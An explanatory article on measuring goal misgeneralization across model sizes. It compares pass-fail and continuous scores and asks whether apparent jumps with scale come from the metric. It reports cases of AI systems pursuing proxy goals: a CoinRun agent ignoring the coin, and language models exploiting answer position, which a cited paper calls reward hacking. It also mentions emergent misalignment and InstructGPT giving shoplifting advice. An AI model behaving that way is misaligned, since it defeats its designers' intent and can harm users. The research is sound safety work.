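# Pass-fail and continuous measures of goal misgeneralization across model scale

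## Goal misgeneralization and how it is scored

Goal misgeneralization is a machine learning failure in which a model that received correct feedback throughout training keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its designers intended. It can happen whenever the intended goal and a different goal, called a proxy goal, call for the same behaviour in training and so earn the same reward. The difference shows only in a situation where the two goals call for different actions. Researchers in AI safety want to know whether larger models do this more or less often than smaller ones. The answer depends partly on the models and partly on how their behaviour is scored. The score may record a pass or a fail, or it may measure how strongly a model leans towards the proxy goal.

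*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard example. The researchers used reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward) to train an agent on CoinRun, a platform video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agent was rewarded only for getting the coin, but in every training level the coin was at the far right end, so "get the coin" and "run to the end" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still got through levels as well as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

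### What counts as goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues call the reward used in training, $R$, the intended objective, and the reward that the agent appears to optimize, $R'$, the behavioural objective. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little of $R$ in the new environment because it acts capably in the service of a different $R'$. To make "acts capably" precise, they ask which of two hypotheses better explains a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what happened in an episode:

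$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

Here $p_{\text{agt}}$ is the probability of the trajectory if an agent pursuing a goal produced it, averaged over possible reward functions with prior weights $\eta$. The term $p_{\text{dev}}$ is its probability if an unoptimized rule $d$ produced it. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if test reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}>p_{\text{dev}}$ on average. In a gridworld small enough to compute both sums, the method gave a 0.9999 probability that an agent produced a path that went competently to the goal's old location, and a 0.07 probability for a path that got stuck. The sums quickly become intractable in larger environments, so for CoinRun the researchers hypothesized a plausible proxy and checked it against behaviour.

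Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extend the definition to any learning system and add a condition. They define a model as capable of a task if it can do the task well after a small amount of tuning, compared with learning the task from scratch. The tuning might be a better prompt or a little further training. The model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the model is capable of the intended goal but its behaviour is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with another. The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally or desire anything.

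The added condition changes which failures count as goal misgeneralization. Suppose the CoinRun agent's vision were so poor that it could not pick out a coin in the middle of a level. It would still run capably to the end and earn little reward, which satisfies the definition of Langosco and colleagues. But if no quick tuning could teach it to fetch the coin, Shah and colleagues would call this a capability failure. The formal definition in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) also requires robust capability. The condition complicates comparisons across model sizes because a larger model may meet it where a smaller one does not. Cases of goal misgeneralization can then multiply because capability grew, even if what the models tend to pursue has not changed.

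In CoinRun, an agent that dies or gets stuck shows a plain capability failure. Running past the coin would be a case of reward misspecification if the designers had rewarded distance covered, because the agent would earn full reward for doing what nobody wanted. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, describe this kind of failure as exploiting a poor choice of reward. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct and the agent scores badly on it.

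Goal misgeneralization is harder to distinguish from faulty feedback in language models, because outsiders seldom know exactly which answers the feedback rewarded. Shah and colleagues list InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model tuned on human preferences, as only a possible example of goal misgeneralization. The model gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned to "be informative" from innocuous questions and carried that over to harmful ones. But OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness above harmlessness during training, so they may have preferred such answers, in which case the feedback was at fault.

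### Distinguishing tests and their three outcomes

A level with the coin at the far right cannot reveal which goal an agent pursues. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, state the point formally. Write $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ for the return that policy $\pi$ can expect in level $\theta$ under the true goal $R$, and $\tilde R$ for the proxy. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal:

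$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

It is possibly distinguishing if at least one proxy-optimal policy falls short of the best true return by more than a constant $C$. The word "possibly" guards against luck, since an agent bound for the end of a level may bump into the coin on the way. (Langosco and colleagues estimated how often that happens by making the coin invisible.)

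A failure rate should count only distinguishing tests, where the intended goal and the proxy lead to different behavior. If 90 of 100 test levels have the coin at the far end, an agent that always pursues the proxy will fail at most 10 of them, so it will appear to pursue the intended goal at least 90% of the time. The same holds for multiple-choice questions. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes language models that were trained on correctly labeled questions whose answer was always A and came to pursue the answer's position. Only questions with the correct answer under another letter can expose this.

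A distinguishing test can end in three ways: the model does what the intended goal calls for, or what the proxy calls for, or neither. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, score their maze agents in just this manner. They put each agent in mazes containing two objects, ran 100 episodes for every pair of objects, and recorded how often it reached each object first and how often 200 steps passed without its reaching either. With $n_P$ tests ending in proxy pursuit, $n_I$ in intended behaviour and $n_0$ in neither, the proxy-pursuit rate is

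$$r=\frac{n_P}{n_P+n_I+n_0}.$$

The "neither" cases distort comparisons across scale if nobody tracks them. A weak agent that falls into the first pit has a low proxy-pursuit rate, but that isn't evidence of good goals. When a language model does the scoring, it can make the opposite error and score incoherent text as misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studies a separate failure, emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples produces broadly harmful behaviour. It counts a response as misaligned only if the text is also coherent, because a judge may mark incoherent text as failing to reject harm. Without the coherence requirement, measured misalignment would rise whenever fluency fell.

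### Four scores for one test

Let $p_P$ be the probability that the model takes the proxy-consistent action $a_P$ in a distinguishing test, and $p_I$ the probability that it takes the intent-consistent action. The remaining probability goes to actions that serve neither goal.

The crudest score is the greedy choice, which records whether the proxy action is the most probable of all: $g=1$ if $\arg\max_a p(a)=a_P$, and $g=0$ otherwise. Running the model with its randomness switched off gives the same result. The sampled rate comes from running the model $N$ times and counting, $\hat r=n_P/N$. Its expected value is $p_P$, but it moves in steps of $1/N$, so a test of 100 runs cannot register a non-zero rate below 1%. This smallest non-zero rate is the test's resolution. Normalising over the two actions of interest, $q=p_P/(p_P+p_I)$, removes the "neither" cases from the comparison. The proxy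 log-odds,

$$\ell=\ln\frac{p_P}{p_I}=\ln\frac{q}{1-q},$$

is zero when the model is indifferent between the two actions, positive when it favours the proxy and negative when it favours the intended goal.

These scores can diverge widely. Suppose a small model assigns a 2% probability to running past the coin, 8% to fetching it and 90% to jumping on the spot, while a large model assigns them 18%, 72% and 10%.

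| Score | Formula | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 1 if the proxy action is most probable | 0 (jumps on the spot) | 0 (fetches the coin) |
| Sampled rate, expected | $p_P$ | 2% | 18% |
| Normalised probability | $p_P/(p_P+p_I)$ | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Proxy log-odds | $\ln(p_P/p_I)$ | −1.39 | −1.39 |

Proxy pursuit has become nine times as common, the log-odds between the two goals are unchanged, and neither model pursues the proxy under greedy choice. All three findings are correct. The ninefold rise matters to anyone who has to live with the agent's behaviour, while the unchanged log-odds matter for judging whether scale shifts a model towards the proxy.

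*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) sets out the same conversions for multiple-choice benchmarks. The calculation exponentiates the log-likelihood of the correct answer to get a probability, renormalises it over the available options, and then checks whether the correct option has the highest probability. The last step loses information, because the probabilities can't be recovered from the top choice alone.

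The normalised probability and the log-odds carry the same information on different scales. A rise in $q$ from 0.001 to 0.01 is invisible on most graphs of $q$, but it adds 2.3 to the log-odds. Brown and Young's results give some empirical support for using the log-odds scale. They gave every object a score for each agent and modelled the chance that the agent prefers object A to object B as $\sigma(s_A-s_B)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, so the log-odds equal the difference between the two scores. The fitted scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. This is good evidence that the preferences have a consistent order, but weaker evidence that the spacing between scores is meaningful. For whole episodes like these, where outcome probabilities are not directly available, researchers can estimate the log-odds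 as $\ln(n_P/n_I)$, which is undefined if either count is zero.

### Where a cut-off can enter

A continuous measure changes slightly when the model's probabilities change slightly. A threshold metric turns a graded quantity into pass or fail at some cut-off. A cut-off can occur at four steps between a model's probabilities and a published claim about its goals.

For a single choice between two actions, greedy scoring treats a 49% preference for the proxy as no preference and a 51% preference as a complete one.

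A CoinRun episode contains many moves but yields one outcome. An agent that turns back for the coin and dies a step short of it gets the same zero reward as one that died at the first obstacle. The time limit in Brown and Young's mazes is also a cut-off, so an agent that would have touched an object on step 201 counts as having reached nothing. Some environments allow a finer record. Shah and colleagues describe a gridworld in which an agent should gather apples, and should gather shields only while monsters are present. They plotted how many apples and shields the agent collected over time.

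Researchers who study open-ended text often have a second language model grade it. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool from Anthropic that generates test conversations and scores each from 1 to 10 for the presence of a behaviour. Its main measure is the share of conversations that score 7 or more, with the average score available as a graded alternative. One reason for the cut-off is that the judge agreed with human markers most consistently at the two ends of the scale. But scenarios with middling averages had the least stable scores when repeated, and a cut-off at 7 can put these scenarios in either category.

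Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, count a response as misaligned if a judge scores it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. They argue that alignment has no continuous, smooth and calibrated metric, and they describe scores from language-model judges as binary. But their own judge returned numbers from 0 to 100, and the result became binary only when they applied the two cut-offs. Calibration is the more serious worry, because a step from 30 to 40 on a judge's scale may not represent the same change in alignment as a step from 60 to 70. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) produces a somewhat smoother score by averaging all the numbers the judge might have given, weighted by their probability. It still uses cut-offs, since it sets a response aside when the judge puts less than 0.25 of its probability on either a number or a refusal.

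Deciding whether a model "shows" goal misgeneralization requires another threshold. Langosco and colleagues require test reward to be "low", while Shah and colleagues look for some non-trivial task on which the model scores near the optimum. Under either criterion, it is unclear how to classify a model that pursues the proxy once in a thousand tests. Intermediate cases occur. One agent in the gridworld of apples and shields had trained only on short episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In long episodes, it kept collecting too many shields after the monsters had gone, but it still took some apples. Shah and colleagues place its goal in the middle of a spectrum between the intended goal and the fully misgeneralized one.

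### Emergent abilities and the forecasting problem

The best-known claim about abrupt change with scale also rests on verdicts of this last kind. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if "it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and they conclude that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. As training compute increases, performance stays near chance up to some critical scale and then rises well above chance. GPT-3's accuracy at short arithmetic problems, for example, stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute and rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters. Researchers have disputed ever since whether such jumps come from the models or from the metrics.

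The dispute matters for proxy pursuit because developers can test small models before they train a large one. If proxy pursuit can appear abruptly at some scale, finding none in small models offers little assurance about the next size up. If the jump instead comes from applying a cut-off to a steady drift, the drift should show early in the small models' log-odds, and a developer could extrapolate it. Wei and colleagues recall a test of word meaning on which GPT-3 stayed at chance even at its largest size. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, but PaLM, a much larger model of broadly the same design, later scored above chance. Scores of zero for proxy pursuit across small models could mislead developers in the same way. But a developer who assumes that every jump is an artifact and extrapolates a smooth trend will be wrong if the trend bends.

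## How a smooth change in preference can look like a jump

Suppose a developer trains six models, each four times the size of the last, and finds proxy log-odds of −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5 on a distinguishing test. In this invented example, the models always take either the proxy action or the intended one. Each fourfold increase in size adds 2 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of the proxy action by $e^2$, or about 7.4. Three ordinary scoring rules make this steady change look like a sharp rise, each at a different model size.

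| Relative size | Proxy log-odds | Sampled rate | Greedy choice | Proxy ten times in a row | Proxy at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | 0.7% | 0 | about 0 | 6% |
| 4 | −3 | 4.7% | 0 | about 0 | 38% |
| 16 | −1 | 27% | 0 | about 0 | 96% |
| 64 | 1 | 73% | 1 | 4% | about 100% |
| 256 | 3 | 95% | 1 | 62% | about 100% |
| 1,024 | 5 | 99% | 1 | 94% | about 100% |

The sampled rate is $q=\sigma(\ell)$, the logistic function of the log-odds. This function has no cut-off, but its slope, $q(1-q)$, is greatest at $q=50\%$. An increase of two units in log-odds therefore adds 4 percentage points between the first and second models and 46 between the third and fourth.

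Greedy choice switches to the proxy when the log-odds cross zero, where the chance $q$ of a proxy choice is 50%. This would happen in a model twice the size of the third. If the ten choices are independent, the chance of ten proxy choices in a row is $q^{10}$, which reaches one half only when $q$ is about 93%, in a model about six times larger than the one where greedy choice switches. The chance of at least one proxy choice in ten is $1-(1-q)^{10}$, which is already close to 1 by the third model.

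Both of these ten-trial rules match standard measures for AI agents. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) defines pass^k as the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed and pass@k as the chance that at least one does. The all-attempts rule is strict when applied to an ability that developers want, but lenient when applied to proxy pursuit, because it doesn't flag a model that behaves well in even one of ten trials.

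The three smallest models all score zero under greedy decoding, so their scores show no trend to extrapolate. However, their log-odds lie on a line that predicts the fourth model's log-odds.

The same effect appears in reverse if the log-odds fall from 5 to −5 as the models grow. Greedy choice then gives 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, and the ten-in-a-row rate falls from 94% to 62% to 4% and then to almost nothing. The fourth model still pursues the proxy in 27% of tests and has a 96% chance of doing so at least once in ten tries, but either column alone would suggest that scale had cured the problem by that point. A sudden disappearance therefore deserves as much suspicion as a sudden emergence, and probably more, because developers have less reason to investigate good news.

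### From power-law loss to exact match

The ten-in-a-row rule is a small version of the mathematical model that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used to explain the jumps reported by Wei and colleagues. Their starting point is the empirical finding that a language model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows. The loss here is the cross-entropy per token (a token is a word or a piece of one), which measures how little probability the model gives to the right token. They suppose that it follows a power law in the number of parameters $N$:

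$$\mathcal{L}(N)=\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha},\qquad c>0,\ \alpha<0.$$

If one token is correct, the loss on it is minus the logarithm of the probability $p$ that the model assigns to it, so

$$p(N)=e^{-\mathcal{L}(N)}=\exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}\right].$$

Now let the task require $T$ correct tokens, as in an addition whose answer has $T$ digits, and give credit only for a perfect answer. If errors on different tokens are independent, the expected accuracy is

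$$A(N)\approx p(N)^{T}=\exp\!\left[-T\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}\right].$$

Schaeffer and colleagues contrast this with token edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the model's answer into the right one. Its expected value is roughly $T(1-p)$, which is proportional to the error rate per token.

Suppose $\alpha=-\tfrac12$, so that the loss halves with each fourfold increase in size, and the smallest model has a loss of 0.8. For ten-token answers, six models, each four times the size of the last, would get 0.03%, 1.8%, 14%, 37%, 61% and 78% of answers exactly right. The expected number of wrong tokens would fall from 5.5 to 3.3, 1.8, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2. Counting only exactly right answers makes the smallest model look unable to do the task, even though it already gets nearly half the tokens right.

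The formula explains a late start better than it explains a cliff. The exponent can be rewritten as

$$T\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}=\left(\frac{N}{c\,T^{1/|\alpha|}}\right)^{\alpha},$$

so a longer answer has the same effect as a larger $c$. On the logarithmic size axis that these graphs normally use, it moves the whole curve to the right and leaves its shape alone. With $\alpha=-\tfrac12$, going from one token to ten delays everything by a factor of 100 in model size. But the steepest slope is $|\alpha|/e$ per unit of $\ln N$ for any length, which here means that no fourfold increase in size can add more than about 26 percentage points. To get from near zero to near one within a single order of magnitude, the loss on that particular task has to fall quickly.

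Coarse measurement can make the change look even sharper. Schaeffer and colleagues name two causes besides the metric: too few test items to distinguish a small model's accuracy from zero, and too few large models. A model with the 0.03% accuracy above would usually score zero on a 100-item test. If the researcher had also trained only the first and last of the six models, the graph would show a jump from zero to 78%.

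Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, consider a task of $r$ steps, each with success rate $q$. They give the slope of $q^{r}$ as $rq^{r-1}$, which makes long chains look extremely sensitive to small improvements. But this slope is measured against $q$, which barely moves as the log-odds rise once it is close to one. Measured against the log-odds, the sampled rate of proxy choice has a maximum slope of 0.25. Requiring ten proxy choices in a row raises the maximum to 0.35, and no chain length can raise it above $1/e$, or about 0.37. Greedy choice, by contrast, has an infinite slope at the cut-off.

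In *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, Alpay and Alakkad (2026) derive the same delay for answers with $k$ separate fields that must all be right. They assume that the error per field is at most $a\lambda^{-\alpha}$ at scale $\lambda$, with $\alpha$ positive this time, and find that the scale at which exact match clears a given threshold grows by a factor of $k^{1/\alpha}$. They state that exact match crosses the threshold "only once" a model reaches that scale, but their proof shows only that this scale is large enough, and a smaller one might be too.

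### When the choices within an episode are correlated

These calculations multiply probabilities as if each choice were independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the tokens of an answer are not independent, but defend the assumption as an approximation that reproduces the general shape of published results. The assumption is even less plausible for an agent that chooses a destination at the start of an episode and keeps walking toward it.

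The exact expression needs no independence. Let $q_i$ be the probability that the model makes the proxy choice at step $i$, given that it has done so at every earlier step. Then

$$P(\text{ten in a row})=q_1q_2\cdots q_{10}.$$

Zhao and Ren define their success rate per step as conditional on success at all earlier steps, so their $q^r$ is exact if that rate is the same at every step. If the choices are positively correlated, the later conditional rates are higher than the first, and raising the average rate to the tenth power underestimates the probability that all ten steps succeed.

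In the extreme case, one decision at the start determines all ten choices. The ten-in-a-row rate then equals the sampled rate, which is 0.7%, 4.7%, 27%, 73%, 95% and 99% for the six models. If half the episodes work this way and the other half consist of independent choices, the rates are 0.3%, 2%, 13%, 39%, 78% and 96%. This climb is much gentler than the 0, 0, 0, 4%, 62% and 94% for fully independent choices, even though the models and their average preferences have not changed.

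*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) contains the general result for trials that share a hidden state and are independent once that state is known. If the chance of success in state $\xi$ is $p(\xi)$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(\xi)^k\big]\;\ge\;\big(\mathbb{E}[p(\xi)]\big)^k,$$

so hidden variation raises the chance that all $k$ trials succeed, and it lowers the chance that at least one does. The gap between the two sides is a useful diagnostic: an observed ten-in-a-row rate far above $q^{10}$ is a sign that the choices were not independent. Correlation can also run the other way. An agent that tends to fetch the coin after an episode of running past it would string together ten proxy choices less often than $q^{10}$.

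Differences between test items have the same effect as a hidden state. Zhao and Ren give the example of a set of questions in which a model always solves half and never solves the rest. With two attempts at each question, the model still solves 50% of them at least once, but putting the average success rate of 50% into the formula gives 75%. The error is far larger for ten successes in a row, where the true rate is 50% and the formula gives 0.1%. Computing the rate for each item before averaging avoids the error.

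### When a cut-off produces a gradual curve

So far every test item has had the same log-odds. In a real test suite some situations tempt a model towards the proxy more than others do. Suppose the log-odds vary across items according to a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. Greedy choice counts the items whose log-odds are above zero, and their share is

$$P(m+sZ>0)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{s}\right),$$

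where $Z$ is a standard normal variable and $\Phi$ is its cumulative distribution function. Each item still flips abruptly from 0 to 1. The items flip at different model sizes, however, and the average over them can be quite smooth.

| Mean log-odds $m$ | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rate, near-identical items ($s=0.5$) | 0% | 0% | 2% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Greedy rate, varied items ($s=4$) | 11% | 23% | 40% | 60% | 77% | 89% |

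The climb from 10% to 90% takes about $2.56\,s$ units of log-odds. In the illustration, this corresponds to a 2.4-fold increase in model size for the near-identical items and a more than thousandfold increase for the varied ones. Under greedy scoring, a suite of paraphrases of one dilemma will therefore tend to produce a jump, while a suite covering many kinds of situation may show a gradual trend. With $s=4$, the cut-off even gives a flatter curve than the sampled rate of the original six models.

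Researchers who model benchmark scores have reached similar formulas. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) models the chance of success on an item as $\Phi(\eta-\gamma Z)$, where $\eta$ is the model's ability and $\gamma$ is the spread in difficulty. The average success rate is then $\Phi(\eta/\sqrt{1+\gamma^2})$. Counting only the items on which success is more likely than not would give $\Phi(\eta/\gamma)$, which nearly agrees with the average when difficulty varies a lot but differs more as the variation shrinks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits each benchmark with a logistic curve in the model's capability, and the slope parameter likewise reflects the spread in task difficulty.

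Model scale can change either $m$ or $s$ in the formula $\Phi(m/s)$. If larger models had stronger preferences, with the log-odds on every item doubled, $m$ and $s$ would both double and the greedy rate would stay the same. But if the mean stayed at −2 while the spread grew from 1 to 4, the greedy rate would rise from 2% to 31% with no change in the average preference.

Items also do not always follow a normal distribution. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns that a benchmark mixing easy and hard items can look stagnant and then suddenly improve, because losses on one group had hidden gains on the other. In an extreme case, the six models' log-odds would rise from −5 to 5 on half the items and fall from 5 to −5 on the other half. The overall proxy-pursuit rate would then be exactly 50% at every size, whether sampled or greedy, even though the models reverse their behaviour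 on both halves. As *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out, a mean pass rate does not show how success probabilities vary across tasks, so the reversal would be visible only in results for separate items or groups of items.

### What follows from a jump in a thresholded score

Alpay and Alakkad state the general point as a theorem. Let $s(n)$ be some graded quantity at scale $n$, such as a model's confidence in an answer, which never decreases and approaches 1. Score it as 0 below a threshold $\tau$ and 1 from there up. If

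$$s(N-1)<\tau\le s(N),$$

the score jumps at $N$, and this can happen even when every step from $s(n-1)$ to $s(n)$ is smaller than any amount fixed in advance. A jump in a thresholded score therefore does not imply a discontinuity in what is scored. Their worked case has $s=1-1/\lambda$ and a threshold of 0.9. The score flips from 0 to 1 at $\lambda=10$, where the confidence itself rises by only 0.011.

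The proof is a few lines long, since any sequence that climbs from 0 to 1 in small steps must cross $\tau$ somewhere. It also suggests a way to check whether the preference itself jumped. Suppose the developer trained 99 more models at even intervals between the third and fourth, so that each step added 0.02 to the log-odds. The largest step in the sampled rate between them would shrink from 46 percentage points to half a point, while greedy choice would still go from 0 to 1 between two neighbouring models. If the preference itself had jumped at some size, the sampled rate would still jump there, however closely the models were spaced. Real model families have only a handful of sizes, so researchers can observe large steps but never a strict discontinuity.

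Alpay and Alakkad also prove that, under a uniformly continuous score, sufficiently small changes in the underlying quantity produce only small changes in the score, though the changes in the quantity may have to be very small. For example, $q^{10}$ is uniformly continuous, but when $q$ is near 1, a rise of one percentage point in $q$ adds almost ten percentage points to the score.

The theorem shows that a smooth change in preference can produce a jump in scores, but not how often this explains the jumps that are observed. Greedy scores would be the same whether the log-odds rose from −3 to 3 between two models or from −0.01 to 0.01. A smooth curve doesn't rule out sudden changes either. Zhao describes a model of learning in which a network acquires discrete skills one at a time, the most common first, so the total loss falls smoothly even though each rare skill arrives suddenly. *Understanding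 AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of neural networks, concludes that the choice of metric accounts for some reported jumps but not others, so experiments are needed to settle the question.

### A jump in competence with no change in preference

The six models always pursued either the proxy or the intended goal. If a model can also fail to pursue either, its raw proxy-pursuit rate can rise ninefold with no change in preference, as it did for the two models that could fetch the coin, run past it or jump on the spot. Suppose that in 100 distinguishing tests, a small agent pursues the proxy 5 times, pursues the intended goal 5 times and gets stuck 90 times, while a larger agent has counts of 45, 45 and 10. The raw rate rises from 5% to 45%, although both agents choose the proxy in half of the tests where they pursue either goal.

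The raw rate is a product of two factors:

$$r=\underbrace{\frac{n_P+n_I}{n_P+n_I+n_0}}_{\text{competence}}\times\underbrace{\frac{n_P}{n_P+n_I}}_{\text{preference}}.$$

Competence rose from 10% in the small agent to 90% in the large one, while preference stayed at 50%. The small agent therefore pursued the proxy in 5% of tests and the large one in 45%. A researcher who counted an agent as misgeneralizing when it pursued the proxy in at least 10% of tests would count only the large agent.

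Competence in such environments also depends on a chain of steps, so it has the same all-or-nothing effect as exact-match scoring. Suppose that reaching any object in a maze takes 20 correct moves in a row. An agent that gets each move right 89% of the time will reach an object in about 10% of episodes, and one that gets each move right 99.5% of the time will do so in about 90%. A modest improvement in steering is then enough to produce the ninefold rise in proxy pursuit.

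Dividing by the successful runs removes competence from the comparison, but it can leave too few runs to estimate preference precisely. The small agent had only ten successful runs, and an even split of ten is compatible with an underlying preference anywhere from about 19% to 81%. Those ten runs may also be unrepresentative. If a weak agent succeeds only when an object is close by, and the proxy object happened to be closer in most of those mazes, the split would reflect the layout more than the agent's goal.

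### Log-odds can exaggerate too

Log-odds stretch differences at the extremes, just as a pass mark compresses them, so they aren't the true scale of preference either. A model whose chance of choosing the proxy rises from one in a million to one in a thousand has moved by about 6.9 units, more than three steps of the six-model example. Moving the same distance from the second model's −3 would take the proxy-pursuit rate from 5% to 98%. Yet the one-in-a-thousand model would make no proxy choices in about nine out of ten tests of 100 runs each, and its user would probably never notice a difference.

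How much a change in log-odds matters depends on how often the agent acts. If an agent makes a million decisions a day, raising the probability of the proxy action from one in a million to one in a thousand means about a thousand proxy choices a day instead of one. The same change makes almost no difference for an agent that runs twice a week, yet a graph of log-odds would look equally alarming in both cases. Log-odds also don't show the total probability of the two actions. If a model gives the proxy action a probability of one in a million and the intended action one in a billion, the log-odds are 6.9 in favour of the proxy, although the model will almost certainly take neither action.

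The best argument for log-odds is that they may be easier to forecast. Schaeffer and colleagues found that scores on multiple-choice benchmarks correlate most closely with training compute when left as log-probabilities, and that the correlation weakens as the scores are converted to accuracy. That finding concerns the probability of a correct answer, and a preference between two goals may not change as predictably. The straight line from −5 to 5 in the illustration was an assumption. A developer with only the first three points could not rule out a curve that levels off at −1, which would keep the proxy-pursuit rate from ever rising above 27%.

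## Re-scoring the same model outputs with different metrics

If a jump comes from the metric, re-scoring the same outputs with a different metric should remove it. The BIG-Bench paper, which introduced a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, had already reported that a model's accuracy on a task could jump while its cross-entropy changed smoothly, and discussed whether the metric was partly responsible. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues turned that suggestion into specific predictions and tested them on GPT-3, published BIG-Bench results and vision models. The claim that emergent abilities are artifacts of measurement comes mainly from this work.

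### GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the four sizes of GPT-3 that OpenAI then offered to the public, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They asked the models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. When an answer counted only if it was entirely right, accuracy on answers of four or five digits showed the kind of jump with model size that earlier papers had reported. Performance improved steadily with size when the researchers scored the same answers by token edit distance.

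As answers grew from one token to five, exact-match accuracy fell roughly geometrically and edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length, as the power-law model predicts.

In a further test, they kept exact match as the metric but generated more problems. On the larger test set, all the models, even the smallest, scored above chance.

Both graphs use the same models, prompts and answers, so any difference between the curves must come from the scoring. The jump in the exact-match curve is therefore not, on its own, evidence that the answers changed abruptly.

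Edit distance is not necessarily the better measure. The sum of 4,812 and 2,739 is 7,551, and a model that forgets to carry a one into the tens column will answer 7,541. This answer scores well on edit distance because only one digit is wrong, but it is useless to anyone who needs the sum. Edit distance might also improve quite smoothly even if a model learned the easy digits gradually and learned to carry suddenly, as could happen.

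Four models are also too few to show that a curve is smooth. The gaps between the GPT-3 sizes are roughly fourfold, fivefold and 26-fold, so a sudden change between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters could look gradual. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude only that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and they explicitly do not rule out emergent abilities in large models.

### Jumps on BIG-Bench and in vision models

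To look for jumps beyond GPT-3, the researchers used an emergence score that BIG-Bench's creators had devised. If $y_i$ is the performance of the $i$-th smallest model, the size of the score is

$$\frac{\max_i y_i-\min_i y_i}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}_i\,(y_i-y_{i-1})^2}},$$

and its sign is negative if the best model is smaller than the worst. A high score means that the total change is many times larger than the typical step. The six invented models whose log-odds rise from −5 to 5 score 5 on their log-odds and about 4.5 on their sampled rate, but 21 on their ten-in-a-row rate. Under greedy choice their typical step is zero, so the score is infinite.

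By this measure, at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. Jason Wei, the first author of the 2022 paper on emergent abilities, had also annotated jumps by hand. The jumps he annotated occurred under only four metrics, and more than 92% of them were under exact string match or multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise.

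The 92% figure fits the artifact explanation, but it is a share of all the jumps, so it also depends on how often the tasks use each metric. If nearly every task used these two metrics, they would account for nearly all the jumps whatever the cause. BIG-Bench often scores a single task under several metrics, and the jumps did not appear under the other metrics, which is stronger evidence.

Some jumps may also be due to chance. Schaeffer and colleagues count at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families. They estimate that this gives around a million combinations, although these figures multiply to only 88,000. With either number, a few jumps could easily occur by chance.

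BIG-Bench had published the outputs of LaMDA, a family of dialogue models from Google, so the researchers could re-score them directly. They took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped and applied the Brier score. For a question with two options, this is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct option, so lower is better. If that probability rises from 0.45 to 0.55, the grade goes from 0 to 1, while the Brier score improves only from 0.30 to 0.20. LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score. Choosing tasks that showed jumps may have contributed slightly to this result, since a jump that was partly luck would probably shrink under any second metric.

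The researchers then tried to create jumps where nobody, to their knowledge, had seen any. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it, on small photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers instead measured the share of images with an error below a cut-off, some cut-offs made the ability to rebuild images seem to appear suddenly. Transformers that classified handwritten characters improved gradually when scored on single images, but abruptly when they had to classify every image in a set correctly. Like Alpay and Alakkad's theorem, these experiments don't show how many of the jumps in language models arose this way.

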